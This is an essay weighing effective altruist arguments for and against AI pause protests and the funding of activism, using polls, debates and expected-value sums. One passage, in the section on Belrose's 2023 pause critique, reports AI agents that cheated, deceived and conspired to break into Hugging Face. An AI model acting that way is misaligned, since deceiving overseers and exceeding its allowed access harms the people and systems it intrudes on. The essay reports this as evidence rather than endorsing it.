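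Ordinary opinion polls could easily miss the effect of a march. When two polls each question n randomly chosen people and about a share p give a certain answer, the smallest change that stands out from chance is roughly:

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If opinion is evenly divided, two polls of 1,000 people each can detect a change only if it is at least 4.4 percentage points. Britain has about 55 million adults, so a march of 300 would have to change about 2.4 million people's minds, or 8,000 per marcher, for the polls to detect it. Polls that ask which issue matters most can detect smaller changes in answers that few people give. If 2% name AI as the country's most important problem, a rise of about 1.2 points would be detectable, but that would still require more than 600,000 people to change their answer.

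Any jump in concern in September 2026 would also be hard to attribute to the protests in Paris, London and Berlin, because Coxon's warning came the same week.

Organisers could produce much better evidence by choosing where to hold some rallies at random. PauseAI UK could pick 40 similar towns, hold rallies in a random 20, and pay for the same survey in all 40 a few weeks before and after. Alarming news would reach both sets of towns, so a larger rise in concern about AI in the towns with rallies would be good evidence that the rallies caused it. The survey would need to ask people to name the country's problems in their own words, as well as whether AI concerns them.

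A similar test could work for politicians. PauseAI UK's volunteers already ask MPs for meetings, and they could draw lots to decide which MPs to approach first. If those MPs then mentioned AI in debates or signed letters about it more often than the MPs not yet approached, the volunteers could claim credit with some confidence. This would only measure the effect of lobbying by constituents, though. Organisers would still have to find out whether a march makes an MP more willing to meet them.

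## What do effective altruists argue for and against protest?

Effective altruists disagree about whether a pause in AI training would be good and whether protest is a sensible way to ask for one, and people hold every combination of answers. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wants a pause and protests for it. Stephen Clare (2023) suggested in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* that a pause could be right but still a poor thing to campaign for. One LessWrong commenter thought a pause would backfire by pushing researchers towards more efficient algorithms, but was glad that radical protesters existed because they gave governments a reason to compromise with moderates. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes both the demand and the tactic.

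### The 2023 debate on a pause

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to push for a pause. The announcement, *Debate series*, listed three planned opening posts: David Manheim on how a pause would work, Thomas Larsen with a policy proposal, and Nora Belrose on the risks. Belrose's post, *AI pause will likely backfire*, criticized the demand for a pause. Her arguments would apply equally to a pause won through lobbying, without protests.

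She expected a pause to do harm in three ways:

- Researchers learn to control AI by testing ideas on real models and fixing what goes wrong. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.
- Chips would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, companies could suddenly train much more powerful models, with little time to correct mistakes.
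- Research would move to countries with looser rules or to illegal labs, and the least cautious researchers would go with it.

A pause that every country joined would avoid the last problem. But Belrose thought such a pause was very unlikely, and feared that any institution strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent global tyranny.

Her worry about chips depends on how long the pause lasts. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years:

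improvement during the pause = 2^(years of pause ÷ 2.5)

The jump would be 16-fold after a ten-year pause, as she calculated, but only about 1.3-fold after a one-year pause. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause and fairly weak against a short one, unless companies spend the year stockpiling chips. Elmore accepted that a jump after a pause could in principle be dangerous enough to rule out pausing. She favoured tighter control of chip production, or a legal limit on training that rises gradually. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage such a careful policy.

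In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that he wanted the pause to be based on an agreement among many countries and international companies. Most protesters want that too. Belrose's point about other countries is still fair, because campaigners who ask for a global pause might get only a national one.

No country has paused, so nobody can check her predictions about what a pause would do. But some of her assumptions look weaker now. She wrote that training would almost surely make an AI less likely to plan secretly against people. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents "cheated, deceived and conspired" to break into Hugging Face, in the words of a Guardian report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. A break-in is much less serious than a murder plot, but it is hard to reconcile with her confidence. She could fairly reply that engineers discovered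 the fault only because they had a model far stronger than GPT-4 to test.

Belrose also expected progress to stay gradual unless a pause disrupted it, but recursive self-improvement could cause a sudden jump without a pause. She expected governments not to restrict hardware, but in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, according to Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*. Such a law would still let chip designers improve their chips, but data centres have proved an easier political target than she predicted.

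Other critics accepted the idea of a pause but thought 2023 was too early. Carl Shulman, a researcher well known among effective altruists, said he hadn't signed the letter calling for a six-month pause because a pause would do much more good later, when AI was more dangerous. He ranked a pause well below alignment research and rules that make companies report on their models. Another contributor wanted the pause to be triggered by evaluations of a model's abilities, whereas the conditional pause that marchers now ask for depends on what rival companies do.

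Elmore replied that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, so it would be reckless to aim for the last safe moment. Winning support would also take an unknown amount of time, so campaigners had to start early. *AI pause* argues for acting as soon as possible, and its readers disagreed about whether a first pause would make a second one easier. One doubted it because the politics of covid may have left people less prepared for another pandemic. Another answered that lockdowns were unpopular because they disrupted ordinary life, which a pause in AI research would hardly do.

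Three years later, early calls to slow down don't seem to have used up anyone's willingness to do so. Chief executives spoke more favourably about slowing down in September 2026 than in 2023. Shulman's stronger claim, that an early pause would use up the chance of a later one, is untested because there was no early pause.

### Would protest cost AI safety its credibility?

In September 2025, Leicht argued at length against protest in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that AI safety researchers have influence because officials regard them as serious experts. Few people outside the field know its arguments, so they will judge all of it by the protesters they see on the news. He pointed to the damage AI safety had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud. Thane Ruthenis had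 expressed a similar fear that February, in the discussion of his LessWrong post *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*. He thought that if people first hear about extinction from "crazy fringe protestors", later attempts to persuade them will fail.

Elmore told Ruthenis that he was projecting a rationalist's reactions onto the public. She said ordinary people don't look at a PauseAI march and think of the Unabomber, who killed people in a campaign against technology. Others have replied that staying calm has a drawback too, because people who hear academics predict catastrophe but never see anyone angry about it may reasonably conclude that the academics don't mean it.

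The experiments on disruptive protest don't settle this, because they surveyed students and the general public, not the officials Leicht was worried about. One encouraging sign for the protesters is that an organiser arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people at a PauseAI US conference in Washington in 2026. But being polite to constituents is part of a staffer's job, so the meetings don't show that staffers take them as seriously as they would a think tank.

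Leicht also warned that organisers could discredit support that already exists. A politician cares about 5,000 anti-AI protesters because they may represent many more voters. If she learns that wealthy donors recruited them, she will no longer assume that they do. This is Lohmann's point about discounting people who would have turned up anyway, and events partly support Leicht's warning. Pull the Plug has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, according to the Guardian report, and Protos has already attacked Irreplaceable as the creation of an AI safety nonprofit. Supporters answer that votes count whoever organised the voters, which is true but helps only groups with many voters. The groups could answer the charge better by publishing their donors' names.

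### Do slogans remove too much?

A LessWrong commenter who downvoted a post about a protest called protests a "symmetric weapon", meaning they work as well for false claims as for true ones. On this view, a poster has room for a slogan but not an argument, so anyone it persuades has changed their mind for a bad reason. Leicht made a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He thought its title showed how crude a mass movement's message would have to be.

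Elmore answers that protesters tell legislators what the public wants a law to achieve, and that specialists can then work out the details. She chose "pause" partly because it is hard to misread, whereas "align AI" means nothing to most people and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything.

This seems right about the division of labour, but it doesn't address the objection that protest can help bad causes as well as good ones. Elmore's own list of successful advocacy campaigns includes the one that led the United States to ban alcohol in 1920, and the country repealed that ban 13 years later.

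Simple messages also leave room for serious mistakes. Elmore had already planned a general protest at OpenAI for early 2024 when news broke that the company had revised its usage policy and taken a Pentagon contract, so she added a demand to reverse the change. Her press release confused the usage policy with OpenAI's charter, its statement of founding principles, which made the change sound much worse than it was. She corrected the materials, told protesters about the error in a group chat and went ahead with the protest. A fellow protester thought this wasn't enough and drafted a public accusation that she had misled people. Researchers also make mistakes, but reviewers usually check their work. Elmore later decided that her first employee would check everything she sent out.

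### Will AI become a party issue?

If one American party adopts the pause, the other may oppose it out of habit. Elmore herself raised this danger in 2023, when she imagined Donald Trump endorsing a pause and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a veteran of left-wing campaigns, calls a split between left and right both a serious problem and almost inevitable.

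Elmore replied that AI would become political whether or not effective altruists took part, and that a varied coalition is harder to pigeonhole. Felix De Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, told Transformer that the group must avoid the polarisation that overtook climate change "at all costs". An exchange under *Shift resources to advocacy now* describes bipartisan advocacy as harmless, which is too strong because campaigners can't control which politicians take up their cause.

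So far there is evidence for both sides. Leicht credits the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn with rallying opposition to a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove the ban. One of the bills PauseAI US supports, on evaluating AI risks, has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. But Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and Casar, who introduced the bills closest to a pause, are all on the left. If Republicans start calling a pause a socialist idea, protesters will have a problem even if they didn't cause it.

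### Does pressure close doors?

Many effective altruists told Elmore in 2023 that protests would make AI companies stop cooperating with safety researchers. Outside testers, for example, need a company's permission to examine a model before its release. The debate contributor who wanted evaluations to trigger a pause argued that companies under public pressure would put their effort into looking safe, which might leave them less time for effective measures that nobody notices.

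Elmore argues that public pressure helps insiders. A company that fears the public might beg outside testers to examine its models, since a good report would calm people down. She drew on her years in animal advocacy, where the Good Food Institute praised the meat company Tyson Foods for investing in a meat substitute startup while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. Some effective altruists had told her they wanted an AI equivalent of the Humane League, but she noted that they had overlooked the fact that it also holds protests.

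Google's behaviour fits her account better than her critics'. They would have expected Google to become less cooperative after PauseAI UK's open letter, but a few months later it gave government testers early access to Gemini 3 Pro. This is a single case, though, and Google has other reasons to please the government those testers work for. A small nonprofit that depends on a company's goodwill has more to lose than those testers do. The subtler objection also remains, since a company might offer early testing just to look good.

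### Do broad coalitions lose the point?

Leicht expects that a movement large enough to matter would soon stop being about AI safety. Few people would march over technical arguments about loss of control, so organisers would recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those complaints are easier to campaign on and would eventually take over. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that passionate newcomers with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding" would overwhelm any alliance. His example was data centres' water use, where the two sides struggle to agree on the facts.

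Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd at the London march that Transformer covered that it may be time to listen when people with such different worries all say "slow down". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab pointed out that the climate movement holds together despite constant disagreement because its members share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. She wasn't sure that AI's critics could agree on one. A musician at the march wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, which is quite a different goal from a treaty against superintelligence.

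Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about existential risk and warning about immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. Leicht, however, fears what organisers will do once most of their members care about something else.

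He proposes narrower groups instead, each with its own constituency. He admires Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by backing laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Groups like this are less likely to drift, and if one embarrasses itself, AI safety researchers needn't share the blame. But a dozen narrow groups could each win their own law without any of them asking for a pause.

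### Do small crowds advertise weakness?

In the 2025 discussion with Ruthenis, Elmore said that her San Francisco protests had stayed at 25 to 40 people, although protests had spread to more cities. Another participant thought a movement that hasn't grown for many months probably won't. That person had joined the protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart, which were large almost from the start, and thought media coverage matters more than years of small rallies. Small marches might even make the public slightly more resistant to the cause, by making it familiar as something hardly anyone supports.

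Elmore insisted that small protests were the only way to get to big ones, an overstatement that she more or less admitted. Someone else gave a better reply, pointing out that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest before Stuttgart, and that after Fukushima the existing movement helped Germans protest in large numbers while much of the world did little. On this view, a small group is useful because it is ready when something alarming happens.

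The events of 2026 fit that reply fairly well. Sign-ups to PauseAI jumped after Jacob Coxon's resignation because there was an organisation for alarmed people to join. But the crowds are still small enough to embarrass the cause. The March crowd in San Francisco would have fitted comfortably into a couple of train carriages. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described it as mostly men, nearly all of them white, with signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". Elmore explains the low turnout by saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

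### Can anyone call a movement off?

The LessWrong commenter argued that a movement can't change its mind about a policy as quickly as researchers can, and that it might need to if, for instance, faster AI development turned out to be safer. Leicht argued that this would be especially hard with AI because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether road deaths were falling. The leader of an AI campaign who proposes a new demand has no agreed measure to point to, so her members may think she has betrayed them. He gave the example of a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for a limit of 10^25 operations, either of which he considered basically unworkable by 2025.

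PauseAI's 2024 treaty proposal contained both of those limits, so Leicht had identified a real weakness. Yet by 2026 PauseAI US was asking Congress for a treaty to halt frontier AI, and Stop the AI Race had moved from demanding a conditional pause to demanding a treaty within a few months, with no sign of a damaging split over either change. This went better than Leicht predicted, but the new demands were at least as strict as the old ones. Asking a crowd to accept less would be a harder test for leaders.

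Leaders also can't control the people they attract. Elmore could expel Stop AI's founders, but she couldn't control what they did next. Her best defence is that angry people would exist without PauseAI, and that some of them stay within the law because PauseAI gives them something lawful to do. Nobody knows how the number of people PauseAI has calmed down compares with the number it has introduced to more radical people.

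### The case for going public

In the 2023 debate, Elmore argued for protest on the grounds that ChatGPT had made it possible to discuss AI risk without sounding like a science fiction fan, and that the public had turned out to be sympathetic. In the week after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% when it repeated the poll. Yet almost everyone in AI safety, Elmore argued, was working on an inside strategy. She added that protest needed little money and could use people who would never have become researchers.

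She also thought that public pressure would shift the burden of proof. Critics now have to show that a new model is dangerous, but she wants companies to have to show that it is safe. Even clumsy rules could help by causing delay, which is the aim here rather than the usual drawback of regulation. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to write an environmental impact assessment. A similar delay would be very valuable to people who think AI could cause a catastrophe within five years.

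The weak part of her case is the inference from public support in polls to political power. Americans can favour a pause without caring much about it, and three more years of majority support for caution haven't produced one. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is encouraged by the campaign against the British slave trade, which ended a practice deeply embedded in the economy. But that campaign took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, and PauseAI's members don't think they have that long.

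Some supporters of protest care as much about honesty as about results. Elmore wrote that it felt wrong not to warn people. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture argued in October 2023 that anyone who privately thinks a sane world would stop building AGI should say so in public, and Bensinger has since accused effective altruists of being too strategic about what they say. This is a good argument against keeping quiet, but it doesn't show that anyone has to march, since a researcher can be honest in an article. To be honest, protesters must also say so when they think a slogan on their own side exaggerates.

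The argument from democratic consent is that AI will affect everyone, but companies and investors do much to shape the rules. Members of Pull the Plug made this argument when they interrupted a technology dinner in London with the words "We did not consent." But a few hundred protesters have no public mandate either, so the argument supports a vote or a citizens' assembly more directly than a march. Anyone who relies on it should also be prepared to accept a public decision in favor of faster AI.

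Lobbying gives campaigners a more practical reason to seek public support. According to Transformer, a network of political funds called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, to help candidates who favour AI and defeat those who don't. That is more than 160 times what PauseAI says it has spent since 2023. AI safety groups have rich donors, but they are unlikely to outspend the whole industry, so they need something besides money that politicians value. Leicht doesn't dispute this, but he thinks public support for regulation already exists and that organisers are more likely to damage it than increase it.

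### Are people who expect catastrophe obliged to protest?

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why aren't we protesting AI acceleration in the street?* The poster wondered why people in San Francisco weren't outside the offices of nearby AI companies if they really believed those companies were about to wipe out humanity. One commenter suggested joining the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the closest thing to an AI safety protest they knew of. By December 2026 there were several groups to join, but Pho still saw a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures.

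The usual answer is that high stakes don't make a bad tactic work. In symbols:

expected lives saved = lives at stake × reduction in the chance of catastrophe

If eight billion lives are at stake and one march lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, a large benefit for an afternoon's work. But if the march annoys a senator and raises the chance by one in a billion, it causes eight deaths on average. High stakes multiply the harm as much as the good, so they don't settle whether to march. They do strengthen the case for finding out whether marches help. The same reasoning applies much more strongly to violence, which is wrong in itself and which the historical evidence suggests would lose the cause support.

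People worried about AI can also make sacrifices for safety without protesting. Matthew Khoriaty turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at about a third of that, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). He may do more good in the fellowship than he would by protesting. The LessWrong commenter claimed that for most people with a background in AI safety, an hour at a protest has negative value because they could spend it reading or doing experiments.

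This defence has limits. Effective altruists have funded much speculative research without proof that it would help, and Belrose thought that much of the early work had been useless or worse. Anyone who supports research that is unlikely to succeed but demands strong evidence for protest is applying two standards. The argument about time is also unconvincing for a protest held one Saturday every few months, since few researchers work every weekend. The charge of inconsistency is therefore fair against people who have never seriously considered protest, but not against those who considered it and concluded that it would do harm.

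Expecting catastrophe can also distort a person's judgement about risk. Elliot Callender, the hunger striker, told Marketplace that he now crosses the road in front of moving cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. If being hit means death, and only his own time counts, the bargain makes sense for someone with less than this long to live:

10 seconds ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000,000) = 1 billion seconds ≈ 32 years

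His reasoning is consistent for a 22-year-old who doesn't expect to reach middle age. But the risk of one in 100 million is a guess, and probably much too low for stepping in front of a moving car. If the real risk is one in a million, he is giving up far more time than he saves. People who base drastic plans on a tiny estimated risk of backfiring can make the same mistake.

### How opinion moved

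In late 2023 many prominent effective altruists were undecided. The LessWrong user jacobjacob arranged the *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* because he was still working out what he thought of protests. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, wrote in *We're not ready* that he had no settled view on whether to advocate any particular policy. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president might cancel, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms.

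By late 2026 the argument had moved. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a post against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". This is the idea that companies, employees and countries worried about AI should stop building it whatever their rivals do. Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause, according to Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. His objection is that a global pause will probably not happen, and that if it doesn't, the world will be safer with careful people still working inside the companies. His reasoning comes down to this:

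chance of survival = (chance of a global pause × survival with one) + (chance of no pause × survival without one)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 50% without one. The overall chance of survival is then 54%. If calls to quit AI companies raise the chance of a pause to 15%, but also lead careful people to leave, reducing the chance of survival without a pause to 45%, the overall chance falls to about 52%. But if the chance of survival without a pause is only 10%, and the same campaign reduces it to 9%, the overall chance rises from 18% to about 21%. Whether calling for unilateral stopping makes sense therefore depends largely on how likely survival is without a pause.

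Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should have a very good reason to continue. He also thought it obvious that quitting and raising the alarm works. Coxon's resignation supports his claim about raising the alarm, but it can't show whether Anthropic is safer without Coxon.

In 2023, forum users were debating whether they wanted a pause at all, whereas here both writers wanted a global pause and disagreed about what else to demand. Some people have also warmed to protest. A MIRI employee who attended the PauseAI US conference in 2026 joined a protest for the first time and agreed with the group's platform more than they had expected from online arguments. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai complains that some people have changed their minds about pausing without admitting they were wrong, which makes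 others more likely to repeat the mistake.

Opposition hasn't disappeared. Leicht called a pause "bad policy and worse politics" in 2026. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replied that he had treated a pause as another gamble, when its purpose is to buy time to improve the odds. A commenter on the conference report thought it "insane" that PauseAI US gives only cautious support to technical safety research. Support in principle has also far exceeded turnout. In 2026 one frustrated supporter counted only a little over 1,000 people who had committed to a planned march on Washington. Prominent bloggers and conference guests aren't a random sample of effective altruists, so their views are better evidence of how the public argument changed than of what most members think.

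### Which disputes could evidence settle?

Several of these arguments continue mainly because nobody has collected the facts.

| Dispute | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do protests cost researchers credibility? | A survey of legislative staff, with a random half first reading about a march |
| Do companies punish their critics? | Records of which outside testers got early access to models, before and after campaigns |
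| Do coalitions forget about extinction? | A comparison of each group's demands and spending from year to year |
| Does protest make a pause partisan? | Polls by party in areas with and without marches |
| Would a pause end in a dangerous jump? | Measurements of how much progress comes from better chips |

The last of these could be settled only partly, because the size of the jump would also depend on how governments lifted the pause. Settling the others would cost little compared with what donors already spend on AI safety.

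Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Belrose and Elmore could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction. Alexander judges a safety researcher's job at an AI company by whether it makes everyone more likely to survive, while Mowshowitz thinks that helping to build something so dangerous is wrong in itself, with few exceptions. Some people would accept a duty to speak plainly even if doing so made a good law less likely. The hardest question for a movement that prides itself on expertise is whether the public should decide about AI even if the experts are sure it will choose badly.

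## Have effective altruists found activism worth funding?

Effective altruist donors have spent heavily on public campaigns for farm animals, and an evaluator of climate charities for a time recommended a protest movement. AI protest groups have received far less, mostly in small grants and gifts from individuals.

### Why a march is harder to assess than a mosquito net

Effective altruists won early praise for counting the "lives saved" per dollar, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. A favourite example was bed nets, which protect African children from malaria. Researchers had given nets to some villages and not to others and compared the number of deaths, so a donor could estimate how many lives another thousand nets would save.

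Political campaigns mostly fail, and a few achieve an enormous amount. If a donor pays for 20 campaigns that each have a 1% chance of winning, the chance that all of them fail is:

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

The donor will probably achieve nothing with the money, even if a single success would have been worth many times the cost of all 20 grants. Holden Karnofsky accepted this in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, arguing that a foundation should make bets that will probably fail, as long as the rare successes are big enough. But a donor whose grants nearly always fail can't easily tell which of the failures were good bets.

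Success can also come too late to guide funders' decisions. The campaign against the British slave trade took 20 years, and a funder who reviewed it after three would have found many petitions but no law abolishing the trade.

When a campaign wins, several groups can each claim full credit. If five groups push for a law that would have failed had any one of them stayed out, each can truthfully say that it made the difference. A donor who credits each group with the whole law will count it five times and think activism is five times as cost-effective as it is.

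Lobbyists can show progress more easily than protest groups because they can count smaller successes along the way. In an early campaign, ControlAI spoke to 70 British parliamentarians, and 31 agreed to oppose superintelligence publicly. A protest group can count its marchers, but it is less clear how much turnout helps the group achieve its goals.

### Does effective altruism neglect politics?

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan thought these difficulties had distorted the whole movement. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of a book by William MacAskill, she argued that effective altruists ask what one person's money can do and so neglect the political and economic system that makes people poor. In her view, their method can assess bed nets but is nearly useless to someone who wants to overturn capitalism, because nobody can sensibly estimate the probability or value of a completely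 different world.

Brian Berkey answered this kind of criticism in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018). He argued that if political change would do more good than bed nets, effective altruists should already favour it by their own principles. If it would do less good, the critics need to explain why anyone should choose it over helping people more.

Berkey's argument works as a defence of the principle, but Srinivasan's complaint was partly about habits. A movement can be open to politics in theory and still fund only interventions that have been tested in trials. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded American campaigns on prisons and housing since the mid-2010s, so effective altruist money does go to politics. Most of that funding paid for research, lobbying and organising rather than street protest.

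Coefficient Giving will even put a price on a political victory. The fundraising letter in Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026) quotes Dylan Matthews, who works there, on the Jones Act, an American law that keeps foreign ships from carrying goods between American ports. Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing teams want each dollar to produce 1,000 units of benefit, on a scale of their own. Matthews says they would therefore pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early:

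price worth paying = (chance of success × value of success) ÷ 1,000

This implies that early repeal is worth about 170 billion of those units.

It is hard to know whether a grant has bought a 1% chance or a 0.1% chance, which would be worth only $170,000. The value of repeal can at least be studied through a temporary waiver, whereas there has been no similar trial of an AI pause. In March 2026 the government waived the law for petroleum products during the war with Iran. Balsa Research, a small nonprofit that wants repeal, found that American ships stayed fully busy even as dozens of foreign tankers joined the trade.

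### Campaigns for chickens

Effective altruists have come closest to funding protest on a large scale in animal welfare. Charities such as the Humane League ask a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refuses, they may run hostile advertisements, ask supporters to post on its social media pages, and protest outside its restaurants until it pledges to stop. Then they move on to its competitors. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends health charities, has repeatedly given the Humane League its top rating. Open Philanthropy began funding cage-free campaigns in 2016.

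The best-known estimate of what these campaigns achieve is by Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities. In 2019 he calculated that corporate campaigns for chickens between 2005 and 2018 affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar. "Affected" means that a bird lives in somewhat better conditions, not that anyone saves its life. For hens, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

hen-years per dollar = (hens covered by pledges × share of pledges kept × years gained) ÷ money spent

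Suppose campaigners spend $50 million and win pledges that cover 300 million hens. Companies keep 60% of the pledges, and without the campaign they would have made the same change ten years later. Each dollar then affects 36 hen-years. If the companies would have changed after two years, the figure falls to about seven. These inputs are invented, but they show why the real estimate has such a wide range. The result depends on when companies would have changed without pressure, which nobody can observe.

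Šimčikas's estimate covers campaigns as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of protest. A company may sign because of a polite meeting, or because it knows what happened to the last company that refused. State laws also make it harder to tell how much the campaigns achieved. About 40% of American laying hens were cage-free by 2024, up from fewer than 10% a decade earlier, but California and other states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens during that time.

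Even so, a funder of these campaigns gets much better feedback than a funder of AI marches. Each campaign has a named target, a written promise and a deadline for keeping it, and a charity can run dozens of them and learn from the failures. The concession is also cheap, since a restaurant only has to buy slightly more expensive eggs. The campaigns are therefore an encouraging precedent for getting an AI company to publish a safety report on time, but a poor one for winning a pause, which would cost the company far more than the eggs cost a restaurant.

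### Sunrise and Extinction Rebellion

The Sunrise Movement is an American youth group that became famous in November 2018, when its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, to demand a Green New Deal. In 2020 Giving Green, a guide to climate charities, recommended the movement's charitable arm, the Sunrise Movement Education Fund. Sunrise had made climate change a higher priority for Democrats, and one of its founders had served on the task force that shaped Joe Biden's climate platform.

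Some effective altruists objected, notably in the 2021 forum post *Why I'm concerned about Giving Green*. Their main worries were that:

- Sunrise might make climate policy more partisan
- it had already attracted a lot of money, so another donation might add little
- Giving Green hadn't shown that it was as good a bet as the Clean Air Task Force, a quieter policy group

Giving Green later stopped recommending Sunrise. That decision was about where the next donation should go, so earlier donations may still have accomplished a great deal.

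Later events support both sides. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history, and Sunrise can claim some credit for Democrats' enthusiasm. But no Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its subsidies. Sunrise doesn't deserve all the blame for that, since Republicans had opposed climate spending long before the group existed. Still, anyone who assumed the 2022 law would be permanent would have overestimated what the activists had won.

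In 2021, James Ozden made a rough estimate of the cost-effectiveness of Extinction Rebellion, where he had worked before founding Social Change Lab. His central estimate, within a very wide range, was more than ten tonnes of greenhouse gas avoided per pound spent, which would beat most climate charities. The result depends mainly on how much credit Extinction Rebellion deserves for British climate targets, and on whether Britain meets them. If a target avoids a billion tonnes and the group spent £5 million, then 5% of the credit gives ten tonnes per pound, and 0.1% gives a fifth of a tonne. There is no available evidence that could show which of these percentages is more accurate.

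### What is an AI march worth?

A donor can do the same kind of calculation for an AI march. In an example with invented numbers, the march costs $50,000, including a fair price for the organisers' time, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing about a policy worth $2 billion to the world. It could also backfire, for instance by embarrassing a senator who was about to support that policy, and the world would then lose the same $2 billion.

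expected value = (chance of success × value of policy) − (chance of backlash × loss from backlash) − cost

The expected benefit is 1/10,000 of $2 billion, or $200,000. The table changes only the chance of backlash.

| Chance of backlash | Expected harm | Expected value of the march |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$150,000 |
| 5 in 100,000 | $100,000 | +$50,000 |
| 7.5 in 100,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| 10 in 100,000 | $200,000 | −$50,000 |
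| 20 in 100,000 | $400,000 | −$250,000 |

The march goes from worth funding to worth preventing when the chance of backlash rises from 5 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. No survey could detect a difference that small. Studies of past protests suggest that a lawful march is less likely to backfire than a blockade, but they can't show whether the risk is above or below the break-even point.

Someone who thinks that the policy would help to prevent extinction will value it at far more than $2 billion. If success would gain $2 trillion and a backlash would lose as much, the march is worth nearly $100 million when the chance of backlash is 5 in 100,000, and about minus $200 million when it is 20 in 100,000. The $50,000 hardly matters at this scale. Two people who both fear extinction can therefore value the same march very differently because they disagree slightly about how politicians will respond.

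The chance of backlash may also depend on who pays. In *The Flood*, Leicht warned that political money which flows "too narrowly and visibly" makes opponents more determined and everyone else suspicious, though he was writing mainly about advocacy groups and election spending in Washington. A march funded by a thousand small donors would be harder to attack than one funded by a single rich backer, but the money would take much longer to raise.

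Because so much depends on the backlash term, research into it could be worth more than another march. In late 2025 Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab asked for $52,747, about the cost of the invented march, to test which messages lead people who are worried about AI to act. His proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), appeared on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. Fifteen days before its deadline, it had raised $0 of the $25,000 minimum. This suggests that donors weren't looking very hard for evidence on the question, though it isn't the same as a refusal by a foundation, and money may have come later or from elsewhere.

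### What AI protest groups have received

In 2023 Lightspeed Grants, a small fund for work on existential risk, and some individual donors paid Holly Elmore to work full-time on advocacy, including protests. The grant was one of very few of its kind. The Midas Project, which campaigns publicly against AI companies that break their safety promises, began in 2024 with about $25,000 and volunteers. Its funds then covered little beyond its director's salary, and it hoped to raise another $119,000.

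PauseAI is bigger, but its roughly $600,000 in funding since 2023 still isn't much for an international organisation. That funding has also been precarious. A reader of the 2026 appeal by da Rui and Fournes asked how PauseAI was telling its local organisers that it had money only until October. The reader noted that local chapters mostly look after themselves, but said volunteers would want to know whether the central staff would still be there in six months. PauseAI US, the organisation's American counterpart, also asks the public for donations to fund local groups, national actions, lobbying and legal work.

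Large funders seldom explain publicly why they turned a group down, so the funding they advertise is more informative than the few documented refusals. In September 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Coefficient Giving invited people to start new AI safety organisations for technical research and the services that support it. It offered up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. A $20 million grant would be more than 30 times what PauseAI has spent in total.

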